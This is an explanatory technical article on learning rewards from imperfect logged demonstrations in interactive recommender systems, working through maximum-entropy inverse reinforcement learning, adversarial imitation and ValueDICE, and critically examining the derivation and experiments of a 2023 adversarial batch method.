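# Learning from imperfect demonstrations in interactive recommendation systems and the risks of inferred rewards

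## Learning a reward from behaviour

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person, such as videos, songs or shoes, from a collection too large to browse. An interactive recommender does this repeatedly, using each response from the user to inform its next choice. Because a choice can affect what the user does later, researchers often train these systems by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number that scores each action. In chess, the rules of the game supply it, but a recommender's reward should measure how satisfied the user was, and that measurement is rarely available. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that users give little feedback.

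Companies keep logs of what their recommendation systems showed users and how the users responded. Some researchers treat this recorded behaviour as a demonstration, an example of somebody acting well, and estimate which reward would explain it. The result is called an inferred reward. Its quality depends heavily on how good the demonstration was, and the demonstrations in a recommender's logs are nearly always imperfect. They include poor recommendations, accidental clicks, and sessions that users later regretted.

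### One session as a decision process

Suppose a film service shows a viewer four titles, one after another. The viewer skips a war film, clicks on two comedies to watch the trailers, and then rents a documentary.

*Adversarial Batch Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes sessions like this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. The state, s, is the information the system has on record when it must choose, which in this paper is the browsing history so far. The action, a, is the item it shows. The user then skips, clicks or purchases, the system receives a reward r(s, a), and the session moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. In the paper's experiments the state summarises the last ten interactions, so the model treats anything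 else that sways the viewer, such as tiredness or a friend on the sofa, as chance. The recommender policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of this sum:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The subscripts indicate the step in the session. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 the tenth reward counts as much as the first.

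Someone still has to choose the reward values, r. A common setting, which Liu and colleagues use for some of the methods they compare against, is 0.2 for a click, 1.0 for a purchase and 0 for a pass. With γ = 0.5, the film session above scores 0 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.275. A second viewer who clicks on three trailers, skips the fourth title and rents nothing scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is higher even though this viewer found nothing to watch. With the same behaviour from both viewers, raising γ to 0.9 reverses the order of the two scores, to about 1.07 against 0.54. Keeping γ at 0.5 but making a rental worth ten clicks instead of five also reverses it (the break-even point is eight).

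The ratio of five comes from Xin, Arapakis and colleagues (2020), who used two logs from online shops in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*. Each log had more than a million clicks and around 50,000 purchases. They measured the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the item a shopper interacted with next was in the model's top ten. As the ratio increased from 1, the hit rate for purchases rose and then fell. The same happened as they increased the discount factor, which they set to 0.5, partly because the average session was only six steps long.

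These are tuning results. They show which numbers help a model predict the log, but nobody asked shoppers whether a purchase was worth five clicks. In one of the two datasets, Xin and colleagues counted adding an item to the cart as a purchase. Liu and colleagues themselves remark that clicks may reflect a user's true interests better than purchases do, which is hard to reconcile with a setting that values purchases five times as much.

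Papers in this field often criticise hand-set rewards. *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2020) calls most of them unrealistic or imprecise. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021) adds that clicks cannot represent long-term goals, and that too many factors affect a decision, such as a bad product review, for a designer to include them all in a formula.

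### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Imitation learning avoids the need to write a reward by training a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, much as a spam filter learns to predict a label from an email. This doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's goal, but without that knowledge the policy copies mistakes along with everything else and has little to guide it in situations the demonstrator never met.

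Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, and a new policy can then train on that reward. For example, behaviour cloning would learn which way a taxi driver turns at each junction. Inverse reinforcement learning would try to learn that the driver dislikes hard left turns and likes motorways, which is useful in a town the driver has never visited.

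The taxi example is a real one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, and later work on recommenders and other interactive systems borrowed it. They give every possible path a probability:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ (zeta) is one complete path, a sequence of states and actions. The list f(ζ) counts the path's features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The list θ (theta) holds one weight per feature, which the method has to find. The path's total reward, θ · f(ζ), is the sum of each count multiplied by its weight. The function exp turns that total into a positive number, and Z(θ) is the sum of those numbers over all possible paths. Dividing by Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. If there are three possible paths, with rewards of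 2, 1 and 1, their probabilities are about 58%, 21% and 21%. Each extra unit of reward makes a path roughly 2.7 times as likely.

Training then picks the weights under which the recorded paths are most probable:

L(θ) = Σ log P(ζᵢ | θ), summed over all demonstrated paths ζᵢ

The procedure compares the average feature counts in the demonstrations with the counts the model predicts. If the drivers used more motorway than predicted, the procedure raises the weight on motorways, and it stops when the two sets of counts match. Many distributions over paths would match the drivers' averages. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, so it adds no preference beyond what the averages require.

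The formula above applies when each action has only one possible outcome. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. This is reasonable for a road network, where a turn reliably leads to the intended road. It is a larger assumption for a recommender, because the outcome of a recommendation depends on what the user happens to do.

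Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 7,403 trips kept out of training. Its most likely route overlapped with the driver's real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. This is good evidence that the learned weights predict driving, but weaker evidence that they are what drivers care about, because other weights might have predicted the routes equally well. They call recovering the exact weights an ill-posed problem, since setting every weight to zero makes every route equally good and any behaviour optimal.

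### From robots and drivers to interactive systems

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem, inferring a reward from behaviour, in 1998. According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, one of his motives was that the reward functions of humans and animals are not visible and must be inferred from what they do. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Russell published in 2000, gave three procedures. Two need the demonstrator's whole policy, while the third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, so it can be used with logs. Ng and Russell recognised the main difficulty, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. As a heuristic, they chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

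*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward, but whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under that unknown reward. This is enough for someone who wants a robot to do what a skilled operator does. It is less useful for a recommender, where the reward is usually inferred in order to do better than the logged behaviour, and a policy that only matches the demonstrator inherits the demonstrator's faults.

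Pietquin (2013), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, later proposed inverse reinforcement learning for spoken dialogue systems, whose designers generally wrote the rewards by hand. Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, tried it on 4,694 recorded visits to an archaeological museum. They applied the maximum-entropy method to adults and children separately and got different weights. Exhibits about architecture lowered the inferred reward for adults (−0.71) and slightly raised it for children (0.27).

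Two years later, *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2019) used the inferred reward to change the system itself. The experiment was a simulation with 64 states and four actions, in which a quarter of the states had a hidden reward of 1 for the user. The simulated users were built to behave optimally, so the experiment shows that the loop of inferring a reward and changing the system can work when that central assumption holds, but the assumption is what most needs checking with real people.

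Researchers still infer rewards from users' behaviour. *GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) treats users' interaction sequences as demonstrations of their preferences and combines an inferred reward with a large language model that re-ranks the candidates. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes recent work that applies inverse reinforcement learning to users' internal satisfaction.

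### Who is demonstrating?

Each line of a recommender's log records a choice by the system and then a choice by the user, so either could be the demonstrator, whereas a taxi trace has one obvious demonstrator, the driver.

Liu and colleagues treat the earlier recommender as the demonstrator. They call it the behaviour agent (also known as the logging policy) because its choices produced the log. In the film session, the demonstrated actions are therefore the four titles it showed, and the inferred reward has to explain why it showed them. Their adversarial method gives a recommendation a high reward when it appears more often in the log than under the policy being trained. The skipped war film counts as a demonstrated action like any other, and the skip matters only through its effect on later states.

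Li and colleagues (2019) treated the user as the demonstrator. The state is what the screen shows, the actions are skipping, clicking and renting, and the reward is inferred from choices such as skipping a war film and renting a documentary. This reward seems much closer to what people mean by satisfaction, but it scores the user's actions and does not directly score the system's. Li and colleagues therefore treat the system as the user's environment, which the designer can change so that the user collects more reward.

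The choice of demonstrator matters. If it is the old recommender, a perfect inference recovers that system's goal, which may have been to increase clicks, raise advertising revenue or clear unsold stock. The inferred reward then reflects users' wishes only to the extent that the old recommender served them.

In practice the two readings overlap, because a method whose mathematics describes the recommender as the demonstrator can end up learning from shoppers. Xin and colleagues used two sets of shop logs that list clicks and purchases but not items that a shopper saw and ignored. As the recommender's action, they use the next item the shopper clicked or bought, though some shoppers may have found that item through a search box. They say that part of their model learns to imitate users. Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same two datasets.

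### What makes a demonstration imperfect

The most basic flaw in logged behaviour is that users can choose only among the items they see, so the log doesn't show how they would have responded to anything else. When the log also omits skipped items, a missing item could be one the user disliked or one they never saw. Xin and colleagues found this to be a practical obstacle, because a model that learns only from positive responses isn't trained to give any item a low score, and so ranks items badly.

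An object's position can also distort the inferred reward. Each topic in the museum had three objects in a set order. For children, the inferred weight on the first object was 0.94, against 0.71 and 0.74 for the other two, while for adults all three weights were between 0.61 and 0.66. Li and de Rijke's explanation is that most children look only at the objects at the front. This is plausible, but the method recorded the effect of position as reward, as if being first made an object more satisfying. Popularity can mislead in the same way, because a click on a video looks the same in the data whether the person was interested in the subject or clicked because two million others had watched it.

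The logging policies also vary in quality. A live service may run many recommenders at once, as Xin and colleagues note, and replace them over the years, and all their choices are recorded in the same log. Some of those systems were good and some were bad, but the data are rarely labelled to show which. Liu and colleagues call the quality of such data uncheckable. Expert demonstrations are hard to obtain in recommendation, according to *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*. Unlike in driving, it's hard to say who would count as an expert at choosing a stranger's next video.

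In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) are unusually open about their assumptions about users. They assume that users try to maximise their own benefit, roughly agree on what that benefit is, and keep using a system if they get some value from it. They allow for noise and call the resulting behaviour "approximately rational". The museum data already cast doubt on the assumption that users agree on what benefits them, at least between adults and children. In robotics, Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, reports that human demonstrations are often suboptimal, partly because of people's cognitive limits, and instead asks people to compare examples.

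The damage this does depends on the kind of error. The maximum-entropy method handles occasional slips fairly well because it assigns some probability to worse paths, but it treats repeated errors as preferences. Suppose a viewer starts one more episode at one in the morning most nights and regrets it every time. Late episodes are frequent in the log, so the weight on them rises until the model predicts them as often as they occur, and the calculation doesn't include the regret. Distinguishing this viewer from one who simply loves late-night television requires a model of temptation as well as a model of taste.

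The method can also misjudge people who are still finding out what they like. A newcomer to jazz might sample twenty records and settle on two. Because the method assumes one fixed reward throughout, it treats the other eighteen choices as signs of mild liking.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much of the range of possible situations and recommendations a log contains. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, put a number on it. They begin with the visitation distribution of a policy, which records how often the policy reaches each pair of state and action, with later steps counted less:

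d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

The coverage coefficient C is the smallest number for which d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C for every pair of situation and action, where μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the log and d(s, a) is its share under the best possible policy. A low C means the log has plenty of examples of what the best policy would do. When there is only one situation, C is at most 1 divided by the best action's share of the log, and the examples below use this upper bound.

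Imagine a service with ten videos and 100 records of showing one of them to the same kind of user in the same situation.

In an expert log of 100 records, the best of ten videos appears every time, and C = 1. Copying the log works perfectly, though it contains no information about the other nine videos. In a log with uniform coverage, each video appears ten times, and C = 10. Copying this log would amount to picking at random, but one can compare the average responses and choose the video with the highest. In theory, with N records, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N when one imitates an expert, and to 1/√N when one learns from uniform data. For 10,000 records, that is roughly one ten-thousandth against one hundredth, ignoring constants.

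Real logs mostly fall in between, where both copying the most frequent choice and comparing average rewards can fail. Suppose the best video appears 91 times and always earns a reward of 0.5, while nine others appear once each and earn 1 with probability one in four and otherwise 0. Copying the most frequent choice picks the best video, but comparing averages probably doesn't, because there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the nine earns 1 on its only appearance and so has a higher average. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a similar example to argue for pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of options that rarely appear in the log.

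If an earlier recommender had instead shown a piece of clickbait 60 times and the best video only 30, copying the most frequent choice would pick the clickbait, while comparing the two videos' averages would work well enough. In this simple setting, the threshold is C = 2, where the best option makes up half of the log. Copying the most frequent choice gets more reliable very quickly as records accumulate when C is below 2, but Rashidinejad and colleagues show that it can fail completely when C is higher.

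This theory is harder to apply to inferred rewards for two reasons. It assumes that the log contains a true, perhaps noisy, reward for each action, but rewards are inferred precisely because the log doesn't contain them. The coefficient C also depends on the best policy, which in turn depends on the reward. Liu and colleagues describe one of their shop datasets as closer to uniform and the other as more of a mixture. They may well be right, but calculating C for either dataset would require already knowing what the shoppers wanted.

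## Learning from a fixed log of mixed quality

One way to turn recorded behaviour into a reward is to train a classifier to recognise it. The classifier, called a discriminator, takes pairs of situation and action from both the demonstrations and the policy in training, and estimates the probability that each pair came from the demonstrations. The policy receives a high reward for choices that look like demonstrations. Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator, which is updated on the policy's latest behaviour. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this method in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning. It adapts a technique from image generation in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to detect them.

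### How a discriminator yields a reward

Write h(s, a) for the discriminator's estimate. As Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, explain, the best possible discriminator satisfies

log h(s, a) − log(1 − h(s, a)) = log( d_D(s, a) / d_π(s, a) )

Here d_D is the pair's share of the demonstrations, d_π is its share of the policy's own behaviour (the visitation distribution), and log is the natural logarithm. The log ratio can serve as the reward. A pair twice as common in the demonstrations as under the policy gets a reward of about 0.69, a pair equally common in both gets 0, and a pair half as common gets about −0.69. The reward depends only on these two frequencies, so it doesn't measure whether the demonstrator's choice was good.

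Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that hand-set rewards were unrealistic, and built InvRec, an early recommender of this kind. They trained it in VirtualTB, a simulator of customers on the shopping site Taobao. No expert recommendations existed for the simulator, so they first trained another recommender there for 200,000 sessions and used its choices as the demonstrations. InvRec reached a click-through rate of 0.643 (± 0.061) and generally beat four earlier methods, though one of them normally relies on a knowledge graph, which the simulator doesn't supply.

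It's hard to credit this result to the inferred reward, because the simulator's own reward shaped both the training and the demonstrations. InvRec trained on that reward plus a bonus from the discriminator, and the "expert" had also learned inside the simulator. Chen and colleagues tried different optimisation methods, but they report no run without the discriminator, which would have shown how much it added.

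The bonus also appears to have the wrong sign. In the paper's formula, the discriminator D learns to output values near 1 for the policy's choices and near 0 for the expert's. The bonus is log D, so it's highest for the choices that look least like the expert's. This may be a slip in the write-up, since Chen and colleagues elsewhere describe D as a cost, and treating it as one would make the sign correct.

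InvRec needs fresh sessions from the current policy in every round of training. A simulator can supply these easily, but a live service would have to show real customers recommendations from a half-trained policy. *Learning to Recommend from Sparse Data via Generative User Feedback* (Wang, 2021) replaces the customer with a "virtual user", a network that scores recommendations and sends feedback to the recommender. The network learns to score through the same kind of adversarial training, with recorded preferences as the expert behaviour.

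Wang warned that when the expert's records are noisy, the learned policy will always do worse than the expert. The proposed remedy adds a term that heavily penalises any reward function that scores the recorded behaviour near zero. This narrows down the many rewards that could fit the data, but it also makes it harder to give a bad recorded choice a low score.

### The density ratio, with two items

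Liu and colleagues wanted a method that would need neither live users nor a simulator, and would cope with a log of mixed quality. They start from the same ratio:

r(s, a) = log( d_D(s, a) / d_π(s, a) )

Suppose a shop has two items, A and B, and only one kind of situation. A makes up 80% of the log entries and B 20%, while the new policy shows each half of the time. The reward for A is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47, and the reward for B is log(0.2 / 0.5), or about −0.92. Training on these rewards will make the policy show A more often.

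That's sensible if an expert shop assistant chose A 80% of the time for good reasons. But the calculation gives the same result if the old recommender merely showed A four times as often, perhaps because A had a higher profit margin, and in that case the "reward" measures exposure.

A log that contains only clicks has the same problem. Suppose the old recommender showed A 1,000 times and 8% of shoppers clicked, while it showed B 100 times and 20% clicked. The log has 80 clicks on A and 20 on B, so the rewards are again 0.47 and −0.92. B gets the lower reward even though shoppers who saw B were two and a half times as likely to click as shoppers who saw A.

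The reward also changes as the policy changes. If the policy overshoots and shows A 90% of the time, A's reward falls to about −0.12 and B's rises to 0.69, so the order reverses. At 80/20, both rewards are zero, because the density ratio only pushes a policy towards the log's proportions. By contrast, the maximum-entropy method estimates a taxi driver's dislike of left turns as a fixed weight that someone could reuse in another town.

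The formula gives an item that never appears in the log a score of minus infinity, because that is the logarithm of zero. Kostrikov and colleagues assume in their derivation that the log ratio stays within fixed bounds, which is a strong assumption for a shop with 70,852 items and sessions of about six steps. In practice, a neural network gives finite scores because it gives similar scores to similar items, but the formula still rates an item that nobody had the chance to see as the worst possible recommendation.

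### Removing the live user

The difficult part of the ratio is d_π, because measuring how often a policy reaches each situation normally requires running it on users. Kostrikov and colleagues designed ValueDICE to avoid this, and Liu and colleagues adapted it for recommendation.

ValueDICE first rewrites the ratio as the solution to a minimisation problem:

minimise over x: log E_D[exp x(s, a)] − E_π[x(s, a)]

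E_D is an average over the log, and E_π is an average over the policy's behaviour. The expression is smallest when x is log(d_π / d_D), the negative of the reward above, plus a constant. Its minimum value is minus the KL divergence between the policy's behaviour and the log's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

Training then becomes a min-max game. One network adjusts x to minimize the expression, which exposes the differences between the policy and the log, while the policy changes to maximize it, which removes those differences. Liu and colleagues use the same game but write r instead of x.

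The E_π term still requires live users. ValueDICE removes it by replacing x with the difference between two values:

x(s, a) = v(s, a) − γ × (the expected v at the next step, if the policy chooses the next item)

This is the Bellman substitution, named after the equation in reinforcement learning that relates the value of one step to the value of the next. To see why it helps, suppose γ is 0.5 and v is 4, 2, 6 and 0 at four successive steps. The first three differences are 4 − 1 = 3, 2 − 3 = −1 and 6 − 0 = 6. Their discounted sum is 3 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 4, which is the value of v at the first step, because the later values cancel out.

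The average over everything the policy would do therefore equals (1 − γ) times the average of v at the start of a session, where the factor (1 − γ) comes from the definition of the visitation distribution. Calculating this starting average requires only the starting situations in the log and the items the policy would choose there.

This algebra can't supply responses that aren't in the log. If the policy would choose a different item at the second step, the log doesn't show how a user would have reacted, so the network's value of v for that choice is a guess.

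### Algorithm 1

Liu and colleagues add a penalty on changes to the policy, which gives their complete objective:

maximise over π, minimise over v: log E_D[exp(v(s, a) − γ v(s′, a′))] − (1 − γ) E[v(s₀, a₀)] − KL(π, π_old)

Here s′ is the situation that follows s in the log, a′ is the policy's choice there, s₀ and a₀ are the first situation and item of a session, and π_old is the policy before the latest update. Two networks share the work. The critic calculates v, and the actor is the policy itself. Both use the same summary of the last ten items. Their Algorithm 1 repeats these steps:

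1. Draw 256 records from the log, each with a session's first situation, a later situation, the item logged there, and the situation that followed.
2. Have the current policy choose an item for the first situation and another for the following situation.
3. Calculate the first two terms of the objective from these records and choices.
4. Adjust the critic to make the first term minus the second smaller.
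5. Adjust the policy to make the same difference larger, after subtracting the penalty.

In the printed objective, the first item, a₀, comes from the log, but in Algorithm 1 it comes from the policy. The algorithm is right, because the second term wouldn't depend on the policy if a₀ came from the log.

Apart from how the actor samples from a large catalogue, this is close to the published ValueDICE algorithm, with two changes. Kostrikov and colleagues mix in a small share (10%) of fresh interactions from the policy itself, so that the policy can learn to recover after straying from the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues remove those interactions, which would need live users, and add the KL penalty.

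A larger change is in the data. Kostrikov and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from a near-optimal policy, whereas Liu and colleagues replace those demonstrations with a shop's log in the equations. The algebra holds for any log, but it no longer gives a reason to want the resulting policy.

### Errors in the derivation

Liu and colleagues write that the min-max game converges to log(d_D / d_π), but it converges to the negative of that, plus a constant. In the two-item shop, their formula gives rewards of 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, which make the expression log E_D[exp r] − E_π[r] about 0.53. Reversing the signs lowers it to −0.22. The critic minimises this expression, so it will settle on −0.47 for A and 0.92 for B. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also gives ValueDICE's reward with the demonstrator's frequency in the numerator,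 which is the opposite of what the minimisation finds.

The policy still trains in the right direction, because Algorithm 1 moves it towards items with a low v. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the policy should minimise v, but Liu and colleagues describe a recommender that imitates whatever the critic rates highly. Anyone who followed Liu and colleagues' description and reused the trained critic as a reward would get a recommender that favours B, the item that appears least often in the log.

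An early equation in the paper also contains a smaller error. It maximises the log ratio averaged over the logged data, when the average should be over the policy's own choices. In the shop example, the average over the logged data is 0 when the policy matches the data's 80/20 split, 0.19 when the policy splits 50/50 and 1.36 when it splits 10/90, so maximising it would drive the policy away from the demonstrations.

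The paper also introduces the factor (1 − γ) one step too early, before the Bellman substitution. In that version, subtracting 1 from every reward always lowers the expression by γ, so the critic could keep lowering it without reaching a minimum. The factor is in the right place in the final objective, and neither error affects Algorithm 1.

### Can the method tell good demonstrations from bad?

Algorithm 1 doesn't use any record of how users responded. Its inputs are situations and items, and each situation is a list of earlier items. Relabeling every purchase in the training log as a click would therefore leave the trained policy the same. Liu and colleagues give one layer of the critic three units, which they say represent passes, clicks and purchases, but no term in the objective connects the units to those responses.

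The method therefore can't identify a bad recommendation in the log and, unlike some other methods, doesn't weight demonstrations by quality. If the game reaches its ideal solution, the policy reproduces the log's proportions, including the clickbait and the accidental clicks. A trained network won't match those proportions exactly. Some of the differences may be improvements, but the objective doesn't favour them over other differences.

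Liu and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to handle mixed quality. They present it as a form of pessimism and cite Rashidinejad and colleagues, whose pessimistic method estimates each option's reward and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. Such a margin typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so with 80 records of A and 20 of B, B's margin would be twice A's.

For a given policy change, by contrast, the KL penalty is the same whether the log has 20 records of B or 20,000. It limits how far the policy moves in one update, but not where it ends up. Moving from 50/50 to 10/90 in one update incurs a penalty of about 0.37, while making the same move in 40 updates of one percentage point incurs a total penalty of about 0.011.

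Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that limiting how much the policy changes at each step can be enough for learning from a fixed dataset. On D4RL, a standard collection of such datasets, they report better results than leading methods designed for learning from fixed data. Their policy starts as a copy of the one that produced the data, so small steps keep it fairly close to the data, at least at first. Their guarantee of improvement also weakens as the policy moves away from that copy.

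Algorithm 1 initialises its networks with no mention of starting from a copy of the logging policy. Zhuang and colleagues also had recorded rewards to learn from, so caution was only part of what their method needed. In Liu and colleagues' method, the density ratio pulls the policy towards the log, while the KL penalty mainly makes the path smoother.

Liu and colleagues compared their penalty with one that keeps the policy close to an estimate of the logging policy, which is nearer to the usual idea of caution. Their penalty gave higher scores. They suggest that errors in estimating the logging policy lowered the other version's scores, which is plausible. But the scores measured how well each version predicted shoppers' next items, so the comparison doesn't show which would be safer with items that the log barely covers.

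When they removed the penalty, the method performed about as well as an ordinary next-item predictor. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for this kind of result. It proves that behaviour cloning is one of the best solutions to ValueDICE's objective when there are finitely many situations, γ = 0 and no new data. It argues that the same should hold more generally, because a fixed dataset gives no guidance about situations it doesn't contain.

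Kostrikov and colleagues reported that ValueDICE beat behaviour cloning on simulated walking robots, even with a single recorded demonstration and no new data. Li, Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment and traced the advantage to regularisation, techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. ValueDICE did poorly without its regularisation, while behaviour cloning nearly matched the expert with a simple form of regularisation added.

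The proof doesn't cover Liu and colleagues' networks or their choice of γ, but it fits their results well. Without the penalty, the adversarial method is roughly a complicated way to copy the log. The penalty probably helps because it's a good regulariser.

### What the experiments measure

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the two shop logs that Xin and colleagues had prepared. RecSys15 has 200,000 sessions and 26,702 items. The other log, which Liu and colleagues call Kaggle, comes from the company RetailRocket and has 195,523 sessions. They trained on 80% of the data, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%.

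Their main measure is the hit rate, calculated here over the model's top five items instead of its top ten. The click figures cover only cases where the next event was a click, and the purchase figures cover only cases where it was a purchase (in the Kaggle data, an addition to the cart).

The paper compares its method with six others. Behaviour cloning and supervised learning both copy the log, and the paper doesn't explain how they differ. Two of the others combine reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and the last two combine reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The methods that need explicit rewards use the usual hand-set values for clicks and purchases.

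| Method | RecSys15 clicks | RecSys15 purchases | Kaggle clicks | Kaggle purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.2107 | 0.2772 | 0.1288 | 0.1939 |
| Supervised learning | 0.2876 | 0.3994 | 0.2233 | 0.4608 |
| Supervised + policy gradient | 0.3012 | 0.4325 | 0.2504 | 0.5087 |
| Supervised + actor-critic | 0.3276 | 0.4427 | 0.2659 | 0.5341 |
| Adversarial + policy gradient | 0.3034 | 0.4204 | 0.2589 | 0.5158 |
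| Adversarial + Q-learning | 0.3249 | 0.4353 | 0.2658 | 0.5374 |
| New method | 0.3314 | 0.4452 | 0.2750 | 0.5459 |

The new method scores highest in every column, but by small margins. On RecSys15 clicks it scores 0.3314 against 0.3276 for the runner-up, or 38 more hits per 10,000 clicks. On purchases in the same data it leads by 0.0025, or around eleven of the about 4,400 purchases in a tenth of the log. Liu and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant and put the overall gain at 2.3%.

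All 16 figures in the supervised learning row, including those for other measures, match Xin and colleagues' published results to the fourth decimal place. A new training run would be very unlikely to reproduce them so closely, so the row was probably copied. Xin and colleagues represented each item with 64 numbers and Liu and colleagues with 50, so the comparison may involve different networks as well as different training methods.

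The choice of network can matter more than the inferred reward. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network without reinforcement learning scored 0.4475 for purchases on RecSys15, slightly above the new method's 0.4452. The same network reached 0.4866 with reinforcement learning and hand-set rewards. *Rethinking Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022) reports 0.4514 on the same measure, also with hand-set rewards. Liu and colleagues had good reason to use the same type of network for every method, but their results don't show that inferring a reward works better than writing one by hand.

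Liu and colleagues also report normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for hits near the top of the list. Under the usual formula, some of these scores are inconsistent with the reported hit rates. A hit earns 1 in first place, 0.36 in sixth and 0.29 in tenth. On RecSys15 clicks, extending the list from five items to ten raises the new method's hit rate by 0.1145, so its gain score should rise by between 0.033 and 0.041. The reported rise is 0.014. For Kaggle purchases, the reported rise is 0.028, but it should be at most 0.018. Unless they used an unusual formula, at least one number in each set must be wrong.

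The evidence about mixed quality is weaker still. Liu and colleagues write that adversarial training with policy gradients beats its supervised counterpart on RecSys15, which they regard as the more mixed log, and loses to it on the more uniform Kaggle log, as theory would predict. Their tables mostly show the reverse, with the adversarial version winning on all eight measures for Kaggle but only two of the eight for RecSys15. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which would add known bad recommendations to a log and check whether the method learns to avoid them.

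Even a reliable gain in hit rate would mean only that the model predicts the log better. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile, 2019) distinguishes predicting the item a user will choose next from getting the user to choose a recommended item. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that a perfect predictor would recommend only what people were going to find anyway. Even so, *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023) found next-item prediction in 22 of the 24 relevant papers that tested a recommender on recorded data.

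It's also odd that reinforcement learning improves this score, since it is meant to give up some immediate success for a better result later. *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte, 2024) proves that, on a given set of sequences, the best possible reinforcement learning policy can't beat the best possible next-item predictor on measures like hit rate. Real models fall short of the best possible, so reinforcement learning can still raise the score, but the gain needn't come from planning ahead.

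Labarca and colleagues then investigated why Xin and colleagues' method improves recommendations. On the RetailRocket data, adding reinforcement learning raised the hit rate for purchases from 0.1601 to 0.1921. They got a similar improvement when they replaced the reinforcement learning part with the simple task of predicting how many items the shopper had interacted with. The extra task seems to help the network form a better summary of the session. They didn't test the adversarial method, but its small gains could have a similar cause. Their starting hit rate of 0.1601 is also far below the 0.4608 that Xin and colleagues report for the same type of model, dataset and measure, so hit rates from different papers may not be comparable.

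Liu and colleagues' other headline result is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, each method needed before it beat the supervised model five times in a row. Over ten runs, their method averaged 9.2 epochs (± 0.87) and the next fastest averaged 10.4 (± 0.49). Every method had the same log, and theirs made about one fewer pass through it. The paper's introduction calls this an 11.53% reduction in "demonstration consumption", which could be mistaken for needing fewer demonstrations. The test doesn't measure how long each pass took, so the method may not take less time overall. It also doesn't show how well any of the methods would do with a smaller log.

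## Weighting and ranking demonstrations

Liu and colleagues' method can't identify a bad recommendation because its data include only situations and items. Identifying one requires further evidence of quality, such as scores for a few of the demonstrations or a ranking of them. Researchers first developed ways to use such evidence with simulated robots and video games, where they could check the results against a known reward.

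### Confidence scores

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, start from a log that mixes the steps of an optimal policy with those of worse ones. Somebody gives a share of the steps a confidence score, which is the probability that the step came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule then gives the share each step would have in a log made by the optimal policy alone:

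p_opt(x) = r(x) p(x) / α

Here x is a situation-action pair, p(x) is its share of the mixed log, r(x) is its confidence score, and α is the average score over the log. In the two-item shop, A makes up 80% of the log and B 20%. If a labeller gives A a confidence of 0.1 and B 0.9, then α is 0.26, and the corrected shares are 31% for A and 69% for B. A method that imitates the corrected log will favour B, even though the old recommender showed A four times as often.

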